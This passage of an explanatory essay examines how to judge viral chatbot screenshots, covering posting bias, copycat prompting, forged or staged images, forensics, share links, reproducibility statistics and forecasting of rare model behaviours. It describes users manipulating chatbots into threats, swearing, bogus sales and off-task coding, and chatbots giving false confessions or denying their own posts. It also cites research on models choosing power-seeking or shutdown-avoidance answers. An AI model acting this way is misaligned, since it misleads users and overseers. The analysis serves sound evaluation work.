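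provoked share of posts = (N<sub>provoked</sub> × q<sub>provoked</sub>) ÷ (N<sub>provoked</sub> × q<sub>provoked</sub> + N<sub>spontaneous</sub> × q<sub>spontaneous</sub>)

The real values are unknown and must vary widely between products and from week to week. If a faulty update made a chatbot talk nonsense to millions, as happened to ChatGPT in February 2024, spontaneous faults could easily dominate the posted screenshots for a few hours.

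The 501 posts also leave out failed attempts, since users have little reason to post a polite refusal. The 10,000 successes might have taken 20,000 tries or a million, so readers can't tell from a screenshot how hard it was to make the chatbot abandon its rules.

Provoked outputs can still reveal a real weakness, since developers build safeguards partly to withstand people who try to get round them. If a user gets working bomb instructions by asking for them as a bedtime story, the safeguard has failed even though the user was trying to get them, because a bomber would try too. It is different when a user asks a chatbot to play a villain and the villain makes threats, because the chatbot has done roughly what the user asked.

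### Claude's "darkest secret"

A post from March 2026 shows that a reply can recur without being a fault. According to NDTV's *Every Night They Kill Versions Of Me*, a screenshot that spread on X on 20 March showed a user asking Claude for its darkest secret. A Hebrew report, Kikar HaShabbat's *בכל לילה אני מת*, gives a longer version of the answer. Claude wrote that every night "they" killed the versions of it that had been too honest and kept the ones that smiled, and that it had survived a genocide it could not remember.

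The post had almost everything that helps a screenshot spread: a well-known chatbot, a hint of consciousness, a threat of death and only a few lines to read. It was also funny. Zee News' Hindi report *Claude AI का ‘डार्केस्ट सीक्रेट’ वायरल* (2026) includes the post with its caption, "my therapist could never". NDTV counted thousands of reactions.

NDTV notes that no major news organisation had independently verified the screenshot, but adds that variations of the question had reportedly produced similar answers. None of the three outlets says who tried these variations, how many times, or with what exact wording, and the outlets' accounts are so alike that they may have a common source. The claim is still plausible, because anyone with access to Claude could have tried the question, and the question asks for exactly this kind of answer.

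If the claim is true, the image is less likely to be a forgery and Claude's answer is less likely to be a fluke of random word choice, but this does not show that anything had gone wrong. Unnamed experts cited by NDTV say the answer is a melodramatic account of Claude's training, in which people's preferences make some kinds of reply more likely than others. A program that has learned from a great deal of human writing will tend to produce a dark secret when asked for one, just as it would produce a limerick on request.

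Anthropic might still reasonably prefer a different answer, because some readers could take the story literally and believe that Claude remembers being killed. But in the case that went viral, the user had asked for a dark secret. The confession would be much more worrying if Claude had volunteered it to someone who wanted help with a tax form.

### Copycat prompting

After a screenshot spreads, other people ask the chatbot the same question. This takes a few seconds, and a striking answer gives them something to post too. These copycat posts can make it look as if the misbehaviour is suddenly increasing when its rate hasn't changed.

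Suppose the chatbot gives a gloomy confession to 30 percent of the people who ask for its darkest secret. Before a screenshot goes viral, 50 people a day ask and 15 get a confession. If 5 percent of those 15 post it, that averages less than one post a day. After the screenshot goes viral, 20,000 people a day ask, 6,000 get a confession and 300 post it. The chatbot seems far more disturbed overnight to people who follow the posts, although its behaviour has not changed. The developer could see that the rate was still 30 percent only by counting everyone who had asked.

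In early 2024, users found they could get Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to play a tyrant called SupremacyAGI. In one conversation it threatened to send drones to capture the user. Microsoft described the behaviour as an exploit, not a feature.

Copycat posts are hard to count. Researchers can merge copies of one image, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked 14 viral incidents individually to make sure each was counted only once. But if forty people ask Claude the same question, they have forty different conversations, with slightly different answers. These aren't duplicates, yet they show only one tendency, and the first post may have prompted the rest.

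News events can have the same effect without a screenshot. Zu compared political conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump. Users in the United States became more likely to state opinions, wrote more emotionally and took more extreme positions, while comparable conversations elsewhere showed no such change. If people had posted more examples of political bias in chatbots that week, the cause could have been a change in what users wrote rather than a change in the model.

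Copycats can also be useful when the original question was an ordinary one, because each person who repeats it informally tests the chatbot. If a hundred people ask how to treat a baby's fever and thirty get dangerous advice, it hardly matters that they asked because of a viral post.

### Complaints about GPT-5

Dai and colleagues provide one of the few numerical comparisons between what people post about and what they use a chatbot for. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, a model to which many users had become attached. From 7 to 14 August, the researchers found 1,332 complaints about the change on r/ChatGPT. At least 406 (30.5 percent) involved emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship. According to a 2025 industry study, such use made up about 2 percent of activity on ChatGPT. Emotional use therefore appears to have been about 15 times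 as common in the complaints as in overall activity.

That figure doesn't measure the strength of posting bias, because it depends on what the researchers counted as a complaint. They included posts that expressed frustration with a version of the product, dissatisfaction at losing GPT-4o and control over the choice of model, or distress about missing conversations. People attached to GPT-4o were bound to be common among those who complained of losing it. Of the 406 posts, 169 were included in the total because they were in the group about GPT-4o's removal and also mentioned emotional limits on the models or companion-like relationships.

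OpenAI's decision also affected these users more than others. If a café stops selling decaffeinated coffee, the people who drink it will write most of the complaints, even if they are few and no more prone to complaining than other customers.

The two percentages also measure different things, since one is a share of posts and the other a share of messages. Somebody might send ChatGPT forty messages about spreadsheets and one about feeling lonely, then post only about the loneliness when the model disappeared. The share of users with some emotional attachment could therefore be well above 2 percent. The complaints also cover a single, unusually busy week on one forum, whose members are probably younger and more often male than the general population. For a clean measure, a researcher would need to find every conversation with a particular fault and count how many of the users posted about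 it, which only the developer could begin to do.

Dai and colleagues instead regard the gap as some evidence of how strongly the change affected people, or how strongly people felt it had. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses posts as unrepresentative, because a count of messages treats a request for a synonym and a conversation that keeps someone going through a divorce as equal. Posts at least let people show which of the two they would miss. The 406 posts may even understate the reaction, since some people who had lost a companion would not have wanted to tell a forum about it.

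## How can anyone tell whether a screenshot is fake, cropped or staged?

Readers who doubted a screenshot of Grok in July 2025 could look for the original reply on X. Public posts leave other traces too. In December 2024 an image circulated of a supposed post by Burger King's X account. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found no record of the post, and none of the thousands of users who had supposedly liked or shared it had asked why it was gone. Most chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders have much less to check a screenshot against.

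A screenshot can also mislead without being forged. Suppose an image shows a bank's chatbot telling a customer, "Stop paying your mortgage." The table lists four misleading ways that image could have come about.

| | What happened | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Forged image | The chatbot never wrote the sentence. Someone altered a real screenshot or made a new one. | Signs of editing in the image; no matching conversation on the server |
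| Real reply, context cropped out | The chatbot gave the sentence as an example of bad advice, and the user cut off the heading. | The rest of the conversation, in a share link or log |
| Real reply, scripted by the user | The user told the chatbot to answer the next question with those words. | Earlier turns, custom instructions or memory |
| Real reply, wrongly described | The reply came from a comedy chatbot, and the caption attributed it to the bank. | The name of the service, the date, the original post |

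Staging and cropping overlap, because someone who scripts a chatbot's reply will usually crop out the instructions. Fast Company describes a user who, in late 2023, told a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to commit to selling him a $76,000 car for one dollar. The reply was real, but the user had more or less written it himself. If he had shown only the offer, the chatbot would have seemed to make it unprompted.

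A caption can be true and still mislead. According to CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), a customer of the parcel company DPD asked its chatbot in January 2024 to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. His caption said he had asked for the poem, but about the swearing it said only "It also swore at me." Anyone who read the caption alone might have thought the chatbot swore without being asked. DPD blamed a faulty system update and changed the chatbot, so the post did expose a real fault.

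People can also mistake the cause of a real reply. In February 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began talking about its mother without being asked, and Reddit users shared examples. It looked like a language model malfunctioning, but Woolworths said the remarks probably came from people's efforts to make Olive more personable, and removed that part of the script.

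Sometimes people dispute what the user typed. In January 2026 an X user posted a picture of a chaotic North Indian street and said that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had made it from a one-line request. Gupta, in *Google Gemini’s AI image sparks debate*, reports that a commenter accused the user of having also asked for haze, potholes and political banners. The commenter and Gupta's outlet each tried the one-line request, and neither got potholes or banners. This supports the accusation only weakly, because an image generator makes a different picture each time.

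### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

Real and forged screenshots of the same product can circulate together. On 14 May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews across the United States. These summaries, written by a language model, appear with search results. About a week later, users were posting screenshots of absurd and dangerous ones. One overview recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, and another told people to eat a rock a day. Other screenshots appeared to show overviews approving of smoking during pregnancy, or suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge.

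Google did not at first separate real screenshots of its AI answers from fake ones. PYMNTS's *Google Scrambles to Fix AI After ‘Glue on Pizza’ Glitch* quotes a spokesperson describing examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". A reply that staff cannot reproduce may still be real. Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* complained that Google called some screenshots fake without specifying which.

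Journalists settled a few cases by running the searches themselves. Staff at Lifehacker got the glue advice, including a brand of glue, and judged that other images had clearly been photoshopped as jokes. Gizmodo also got the glue advice, as well as an answer suggesting that Barack Obama was Muslim.

In *AI Overviews*, its own account published on 30 May, Google confirmed that the rock and glue answers were real. Google said that hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, and the search had found a satirical article republished by a geological software company. The glue answer came from a discussion forum. But Google wrote that dangerous overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared".

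Google encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. By then this was a poor test, because the company had spent days removing bad answers. If a search on smoking in pregnancy brought up nothing alarming, Google might have deleted the overview, or it might never have existed. But a search could still confirm that an answer was real. On 12 June, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still described glue on pizza as a persistent recommendation.

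Google's denial deserves some weight, since the company had access to its own records and admitted to answers that made it look foolish. But it did not say how it had established that the other overviews never appeared, which would be hard to show for a service that receives billions of queries a day, worded in many different ways. In the same post, Google acknowledged that some overviews broke its content policies, including some that were potentially harmful, but put the rate at fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview.

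The correction did not reach all readers. PYMNTS had listed smoking while pregnant alongside glue and rocks, as if all three were equally well established. Quartz covered Google's post in an article that also stated as fact that AI Overviews had suggested jumping from the bridge. Google had named topics rather than particular images, so an editor who wanted to correct these claims had little besides the company's word to rely on.

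### Two restaurant chatbots, March and April 2026

In March 2026 Nishant Hooda, chief executive of Docket, posted an exchange on LinkedIn in which Pepper, the customer service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, answered coding questions. Chipotle's communications manager told the trade publication CIO that "the viral post was Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code.

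Outsiders could not check her claim about the image without the original conversation, but anyone could test her claim about the product by asking Pepper to write some code.

Some background facts favour Chipotle. TechTarget had earlier reported that Pepper used natural language processing, a broad term that covers older chatbots that match requests to prepared answers. Pepper also dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and runs on a conversation system called Amelia. However, Amelia's maker could have added a language model since then.

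Later accounts contradict the denial. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers discovered in March that Pepper could answer complex coding questions and write new code. By June, Rob Dezendorf, a Brooklyn technologist, had released ChipotlAI Max, a program that passed users' coding requests to Pepper. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes the project's own description, which claimed that Pepper could solve programming puzzles and was "still live". According to Gizmodo, Chipotle then quickly changed its product to block such use.

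A working program is much better evidence than a screenshot, because anyone could run it while the connection lasted. More than 800 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had starred the project. However, its creator said it started as a joke inspired by the viral posts, and the Gizmodo article does not mention its reporter testing the program.

CX Foundation wrote on 24 March that Chipotle had already "rectified the issue", which also conflicts with the company's denial. It did not say how it knew. A refusal from Pepper to write code would not have shown that Chipotle had fixed anything, because a chatbot that had never been able to code would also have refused.

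Chipotle had an interest in denying an embarrassing story. CX Foundation names Docket among the suppliers of tools for testing customer service chatbots, so a story about a poorly tested chatbot could have helped Hooda's business. Neither interest proves that anyone lied. The case is still disputed, but Pepper probably could write code at some point in 2026, which would make Chipotle's claim about the product wrong. Hooda's image could still have been edited, though he would have had little reason to fake an answer that Pepper would have given on request.

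In April, LinkedIn posts and videos claimed that McDonald's support assistant had debugged Python programs. Grok wrote a summary for X's trending news that reported 1.6 million views for the claim and treated it as something users had tested. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent.

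An anonymous source's account of an unpublished investigation is hard to judge, particularly without knowing what the investigators searched. A better reason for doubt is that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, as Fast Company noted. If the assistant had been giving free programming help, people who tried it should have had different conversations and posted at least a few of them. Olive's remarks about its mother are more credible partly because several users shared examples.

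The McDonald's story was plausible because users had recently persuaded Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to answer questions unrelated to shopping. That precedent makes a real leak at McDonald's more likely, but it also makes a forgery easier to believe. Restaurant Business reports that dealing with invented stories about restaurant chains has become routine for some public relations teams, and cites a TikTok user's claim that Texas Roadhouse hid cameras in its lights.

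### Gemini, KFC and asking the chatbot

Another set of screenshots, posted on X in 2026, showed a user repeatedly asking Gemini why KFC is called KFC. Gemini's replies grew shorter and more dramatic. It joked about shutting down its servers and, when the user mentioned ChatGPT, made a remark about finding him. The post had passed 14.7 million views when Business Today reported on it. Nobody had verified the conversation, and Google had not commented.

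The images could be forged. They could also show real replies from a chatbot that the user had told to act like an exasperated comedian, either earlier in the conversation or in his settings. Or Gemini may have started joking without being told to after being asked the same question repeatedly, in which case the screenshots would be what they seemed. An outsider cannot tell from the images alone which explanation is right.

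Business Today asked Gemini whether it could make a threatening remark by accident, or talk that way if a user wanted an unfiltered friend. Gemini repeatedly denied that it would produce such a reply on its own. It called the screenshots a staged meme, citing the creator's watermark, the scripted punchlines and the lack of verification. Business Today correctly told readers that Gemini's answers did not prove the screenshots were fake.

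Gemini doesn't have access to other people's conversations, so it can't check whether the KFC exchange took place. It generates a likely answer from the text it is given, and the likely answer to "Do you threaten people?" is no. Anyone who had read about the post could have given the same reasons for doubting it. One was the watermark, but a watermark identifies who wants credit for the images, and people put watermarks on genuine pictures too.

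A chatbot's confession is no more reliable than its denial. *All hail to Cockroaches!* (2026), from the Pakistani broadcaster Geo.tv, describes an exchange in which a questioner asked Google's AI for a link to a post that had started an Indian protest movement. The AI gave a series of bad excuses and, when the questioner kept pressing, said it had made up the whole news story, explaining, "I panicked computationally." The story was true, and the AI retracted its confession a few messages later. Grok made the opposite error in July 2025, when it denied having written its own posts.

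Showing the image to a different chatbot doesn't help much either. In February, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about circulating claims. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models it asked about an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window wrongly described the picture as real.

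### What the image itself can reveal

Specialists in image forensics look for traces of editing. *Evidence-Guided Detection, Localization and Explanation for Text-Centric Image Forensics* (2026) lists badly blended edges, breaks in the background and mismatched compression as traces that can appear around altered letters. Common image formats compress pictures by discarding fine detail. A word pasted in from another picture has lost different detail than the area around it, and software can sometimes measure the difference even when people can't see it.

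Chat windows offer few of these traces. A forger altering a shop sign in a photograph has to match the shadows, the grain and the angle of the letters. A chat window has standard letters on a plain background, which any computer can draw perfectly. *Visual Text Processing* (2025), a review, notes that altered text is harder to detect in documents than in street scenes because the visual clues are subtler. Most of a chat screenshot is also flat, and *X-Edit* (2025), which presents a method for finding AI edits, leaves better detection in flat areas to future work.

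*DF-Net* (2025) notes that social networks automatically compress and resize images, which removes information that detectors need. *So-Fake* (2025) adds that pictures on these networks often contain mixed traces of editing, and that new image generators keep appearing. By the time a screenshot goes viral, people may have saved, cropped and reposted it many times, and each copy can carry marks of harmless editing.

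*Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (2025) compared methods for finding the altered parts of AI-edited pictures. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of the altered area a method finds with the share of the area it flags that really is altered. A perfect score is 1, and existing methods that examine a picture after the fact generally scored below 0.7. The paper proposes treating an image in advance so that later edits stand out, but a user who takes an ordinary screenshot has not done this.

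Researchers have also begun to test detectors on unfamiliar forgeries. *TextShield-R1* (2026) introduces a collection of locally altered and wholly AI-generated images of text, with separate tests for image sources, forgery methods and ten languages absent from a detector's training data. The images show documents, street scenes and identity cards, so a detector that scores well on them may not do as well on chat windows. However, *ForensicHub* (2025), a shared framework for testing such detectors, cites a paper called *Learning to locate the text forgery in smartphone screenshots*.

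A detector can also flag a real image as fake. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) warns that flagging a picture that has only been resized, recompressed or colour-corrected can "wrongly discredit genuine evidence". People may also have good reason to edit a real screenshot, such as blacking out their name before posting a chatbot's dangerous reply.

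Even a perfect detector of edited images would miss some forgeries. A forger can change the words on a web page in the browser and then take a screenshot. The browser displays the false words just as it would real ones, so the image itself is unedited. Image forensics also cannot expose a scripted reply or a false caption, because the picture is genuine in both cases.

Provenance marks, which record where an image came from, are more decisive when they are present. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how a journalist used one to check a picture of an employee badge sent by a supposed whistleblower. Google's image generators embed an invisible watermark called SynthID, which Gemini can detect. When the journalist uploaded the picture, Gemini reported that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of it. This was more reliable than asking a chatbot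 for its opinion, because the answer was based on a mark in the file.

A missing mark is only weak evidence that a screenshot is real, because a forger may have used another company's generator or an ordinary image editor, or edited the page in a browser. A mark can also have an innocent explanation. For example, a user may have asked Google's AI to blur a name in a real screenshot.

### Recordings, share links and the person who posted

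A screen recording is harder to fake than a still image, but a recording of an altered web page still shows the altered words. Its value as evidence depends mostly on what the user does while recording. Reloading the page normally makes the browser fetch the conversation from the server again, which removes any words changed only in the browser. Scrolling to the top shows context that a screenshot may have cropped out, and opening the settings can reveal custom instructions. A ten-second clip of a reply appearing on screen includes none of these checks. In the McDonald's case, the videos drew the same suspicion as the screenshots.

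Share links are even better evidence. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, who collected transcripts from X, write that public share links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is largely right about the text on the page, since the chatbot service stores the conversation and sends it to whoever opens the link, so the person who posts the link can't change a reply. Readers have to open the link on the service's own site, because a picture of a shared page is as easy to forge as any other screenshot, and a forger could copy the page to a similar address.

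But an authentic conversation can still be staged. Suppose a user puts this in their custom instructions: "If I ask about KFC more than twice, become menacing." The user then opens a new chat, asks about KFC three times and shares the link. The conversation is real and complete, but readers will think the chatbot became menacing without being told to, because a ChatGPT share link does not show custom instructions. Saved memories can mislead readers in the same way, even when the user doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

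A link can show that the service produced a reply, which rules out a forged image. A link to the whole conversation also restores anything the user cropped out of a screenshot. But a link can't rule out that the user scripted the reply through settings, and it may not correct a false caption unless readers open it and read to the end.

The lack of a working link to the conversation is only weak evidence of forgery, since the user may have deleted the link or may not want strangers to read the rest.

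Questioning the person who posted the screenshot can help expose a fake. A genuine user can often supply the date, the model, the surrounding messages and their settings, and can share some of these privately, while a forger has to invent them all consistently. Platformer's journalist asked his source for colleagues who could help him understand a document, and the source replied, "Not really." When the journalist asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his account a few hours later. A frightened employee might have done the same, so his disappearance was suspicious mainly because the badge had already turned out to be artificial.

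### Server logs and the developer's word

The developer can often settle the matter by finding the conversation on its servers. With the user's account name and the time, staff can compare the screenshot with the stored text. If they have kept a record of the settings in use at the time, they can also see any instructions that shaped the reply. Without an account name, they may have to search stored conversations for the words in the image, which is slower and raises privacy questions.

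If a company can't find the chat in its records, the screenshot may still be real. The user may have deleted the chat, the company may not keep records for long enough, or the reply may have come from another firm's app that uses the same model. A company like Chipotle, which gets its chatbot technology from a supplier, may need the supplier's help to search the records.

Outsiders usually see only the company's conclusion, so they have to judge a denial by its wording. "We could not reproduce it" may mean that an employee typed the question a few times. The strength of "We found no evidence" depends on where the company looked. "We checked our records for that account and the conversation does not exist" would be much stronger, since it describes a specific search that a regulator or court could later examine. As reported, none of the denials from Google, Chipotle or the McDonald's source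 was that specific.

Customers and companies can both have a financial reason to mislead. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a discount its chatbot invented. If a company has to honour what its chatbot promises, a customer can profit by forging a promise, and the company can save money by denying a real one.

Developers can also be wrong about their own products. In February 2025 Google promoted Gemini with an advertisement in which it appeared to write a description of smoked Gouda for a cheese shop. Viewers objected to the description's claim that Gouda makes up 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption. According to Android Central's *Google's incorrect Gemini response was actually faked entirely for Super Bowl ad*, a senior Google executive replied that this was "not a hallucination" and that Gemini was "grounded in the Web". But Gemini had not written the text,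 which had been on the shop's website for years. Android Police's *This Gemini ad tries to pass off writing from 2020 as AI-generated* links to a copy archived in August 2020, before Gemini existed.

The Google executive may not have known this when he replied, but the company had presented a person's writing as a chatbot's, and he defended the result without mentioning where it came from. Journalists at The Verge exposed this by finding the same words elsewhere on the web. That check takes little effort, but it only catches people who copy text that is already public.

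### How many are forged?

No study appears to have measured what share of viral chatbot screenshots are forged. Google referred to a "very large number" but gave no count, and it was describing one product during one unusual fortnight. Researchers could count the forgeries that fact-checkers have exposed, but they would miss the convincing ones. A proper estimate would need a random sample of posts and a developer willing to look for each conversation in its logs. Some cases would still be undecided because users delete chats.

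Without knowing what share of screenshots are forged, nobody can tell how often a detector's flags are right. Suppose a detector catches 70 percent of forged screenshots and wrongly flags 10 percent of real ones (these numbers are invented). If 100 of 1,000 screenshots are forged, it will flag 70 forgeries and 90 real images, so most of its flags will be wrong. If 500 are forged, it will flag 350 forgeries and 50 real images, so seven in eight flags will be right.

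## Why is the behaviour in a screenshot so hard to reproduce?

In January 2024 an Instagram user posted a video in which a woman asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, what "they" were spraying in our skies. Alexa answered that it was nano plastics, aluminium and barium, and linked them to a programme for cooling the planet. No scientific evidence supports this claim, which is a version of the chemtrails conspiracy theory. Two days later a fact-checking site asked Alexa the same question, and it answered, "Sorry, I don't know that one."

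Anyone who knew only about that test might have concluded that the video was fake. But Lead Stories' *Video with Alexa answer is not proof of chemtrails conspiracy theory* (2024) reports that Amazon confirmed the recording was authentic. The company had learned of the wrong answer earlier that week and corrected it. The correction may have been narrow, because on 1 February another video showed Alexa giving a similar answer to a differently worded question. Amazon corrected that answer too after hearing about it, according to Lead Stories' *Alexa answers do not prove chemtrails conspiracy theory* (2024).

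Reproducing a reported behaviour means getting it again under known conditions. A tester who copies the words in a screenshot into a new chat usually knows only a few of the original conditions and can control even fewer.

### Why the same question gets a different answer

A chatbot picks each word at random from the likely ones, so a test can fail to reproduce the behaviour by chance alone. The exact wording of a long reply will almost never recur, even if the chatbot gives the same bad advice every time, so it makes more sense to look for the same advice than for the same words.

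Programmers who use a model directly can often turn off the random choice by setting a value called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely word. Even then the replies can differ, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains one reason. A server processes several people's requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up numbers. The chips round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different total. A reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

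*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that replies diverged when the server reused stored work instead of calculating everything afresh. The requests were sent one at a time, so processing several together did not cause the difference. The paper also cites a study in which test scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

Rounding differences probably explain few of the very rare replies. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares several chips and batch sizes, and reports negligible effects on probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant effects on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding will therefore seldom make a one-in-a-thousand word likely, but it matters more when two words are about equally likely.

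Earlier messages that a screenshot leaves out can strongly affect the chatbot's reply. For example, a screenshot might show a chatbot telling someone to skip tonight's dose of a blood thinner. Ten messages earlier, the user may have typed that her surgeon had told her to stop the drug the night before her operation. A tester who only asks whether to skip a dose gets a warning to consult a doctor, and decides that the screenshot is fake. The tester can guess at the missing messages, but each guess creates a different conversation.

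Memory and custom instructions are even harder to guess. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test of ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok with two invented users. One trusted mainstream institutions, and the other preferred alternative sources and was more conspiratorial. Neither had expressed any belief about the climate. When the testers asked about it, the chatbots' responses ranged from still giving scientific information to encouraging the test users to follow climate deniers. A tester whose account has a different history might never get such a recommendation.

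Alexa users can record responses that play only on their own device. According to PolitiFact's *Chemtrails are not real no matter what Alexa says*, Amazon has used this to explain some answers that nobody else could get.

The user and the tester may also be using different versions of the chatbot. Companies often try a change on a small share of users, which Anthropic calls a "canary" group, and someone in that group may see a fault that nobody else can reproduce. The company may also later change the chatbot for everyone while keeping the same name. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o by the end of April 2025, so anyone who tried in May to reproduce the screenshot about stopping medication was testing a different version.

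If the chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on what it finds that day. Full Fact puts its questions to chatbots just before it publishes each fact check, partly to see how its own articles affect the answers. A tester who asks a week later may get a correct answer that the chatbot has taken from the fact check. Search results can also make an answer worse, as when Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" joke and repeated it.

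Finally, the developer may already have repaired the fault, as Amazon had with Alexa's answer and Google with some of its AI Overviews.

### How many tries are enough?

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that one run does not show it is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent runs all fail to show it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

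(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If a reply never appears in *n* attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A journalist who asks a question 20 times without getting the reported reply has shown only that the rate is probably below about 15 percent. After 1,000 failed attempts, the bound is 0.3 percent.

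The same formula gives the number of runs that a tester needs in order to have a good chance of seeing a rare behaviour.

| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | Chance in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 300,000 |

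If ten million people asked a chatbot the same question and one in 100,000 got an alarming reply, a hundred people would have a genuine screenshot that hardly anyone else could reproduce. Someone trying to reproduce it would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing such a reply. At one run every ten seconds, that would take five weeks of typing day and night.

How much a failed test should count against a screenshot depends on how common the behaviour is supposed to be. Suppose a reader thinks a screenshot is as likely to be real as forged, and then 20 attempts to reproduce it fail. If the real chatbot would give such a reply half the time, the chance of 20 failures in a row is about one in a million, so the image is almost certainly forged. If it would give the reply once in 100 runs, the chance is 82 percent, and the reader's confidence that the image is real should drop only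 from 50 to 45 percent. A few failed attempts can refute a caption that reads "it says this every time", but they are only weak evidence against the claim that it happened once.

The calculation also assumes that the tester has matched the user's conditions and that the runs are independent. The runs may not be independent if the tester has memory switched on, because earlier attempts can shape later ones. If the user had a custom instruction that the tester lacks, even 300,000 failed attempts would give the rate for a different setup.

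### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer runs

Developers face a similar problem before release, when they can test a few thousand questions on a product that may receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic, offers a way to predict from a small test what will turn up in far more queries.

A question that gets a harmless reply today may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers call this chance the question's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by asking the question many times and counting the harmful replies. For one specific reply, they can instead multiply together the probabilities the model gives to each word in the reply. This takes only a single pass through the model and can measure chances far too small to show up in repeated runs.

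Much of the risk usually comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability tends to rise as the number of questions grows. The method measures that rise within the test and extrapolates it to larger numbers of questions. In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 questions. The top one in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−4</sup>, and the top one in 1,000 reaches 10<sup>−3</sup>. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes that each further tenfold step shrinks it by the same proportion, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. Among 100,000 questions, the developer should therefore expect one that gets the harmful reply about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for the worst question in the test.

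In the paper's notation, each elicitation probability *p* becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Let *S*(ψ) be the share of questions that score higher than ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and read off where it will be for rarer questions.

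They tested this on computer-written questions that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but it could still help a developer tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion. Across the settings they tried, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

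Another experiment bears more directly on hidden context. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in different fields and with different personalities, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to seek power or to avoid being switched off. They could predict fairly well how likely the bad answer would be under the worst system prompt, with an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that a model might not pick the same option in a real conversation.

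Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on sets of questions at most a thousand times larger than the test. They also assumed that people would keep asking the same kinds of question, but a viral screenshot can quickly change what people ask. Such a forecast covers a whole population of questions, so it cannot be used to authenticate any one image.

A developer with the full conversation could still check a disputed screenshot with little computation, by putting the stored text back into the same version of the model and calculating how likely the decisive word was at the point where it appeared. A probability of 1 in 1,000 would make the screenshot plausible even if every retest had failed to reproduce it. If the word was among the very unlikely ones that the software discards before choosing, the reply is very unlikely to have come from that setup when it was working properly.

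*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for some questions, a harmful reply appears only after 10,000 or more samples. To estimate such rare events, it uses importance sampling, which tests an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain bad reply in 1 run out of 10 and the original would give it in 1 out of 100,000, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a case. A thousand runs of the altered model then produce about 100 examples, enough for a usable estimate of the original's rate, while a thousand runs of the original would probably produce none.

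*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the correction can go badly wrong when the original model sometimes gives bad replies that the altered one almost never does. When one of these does turn up, it gets an enormous weight and can distort the whole estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) run the original model instead of an altered one. They pause at intervals and devote more of the remaining runs to the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

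Most of this requires more access to the model than a journalist with a chat window has. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for models that can only be observed from outside and applies it to twelve of them, but the behaviour it measures is excessive use of computing resources, which is seldom the subject of a viral screenshot.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

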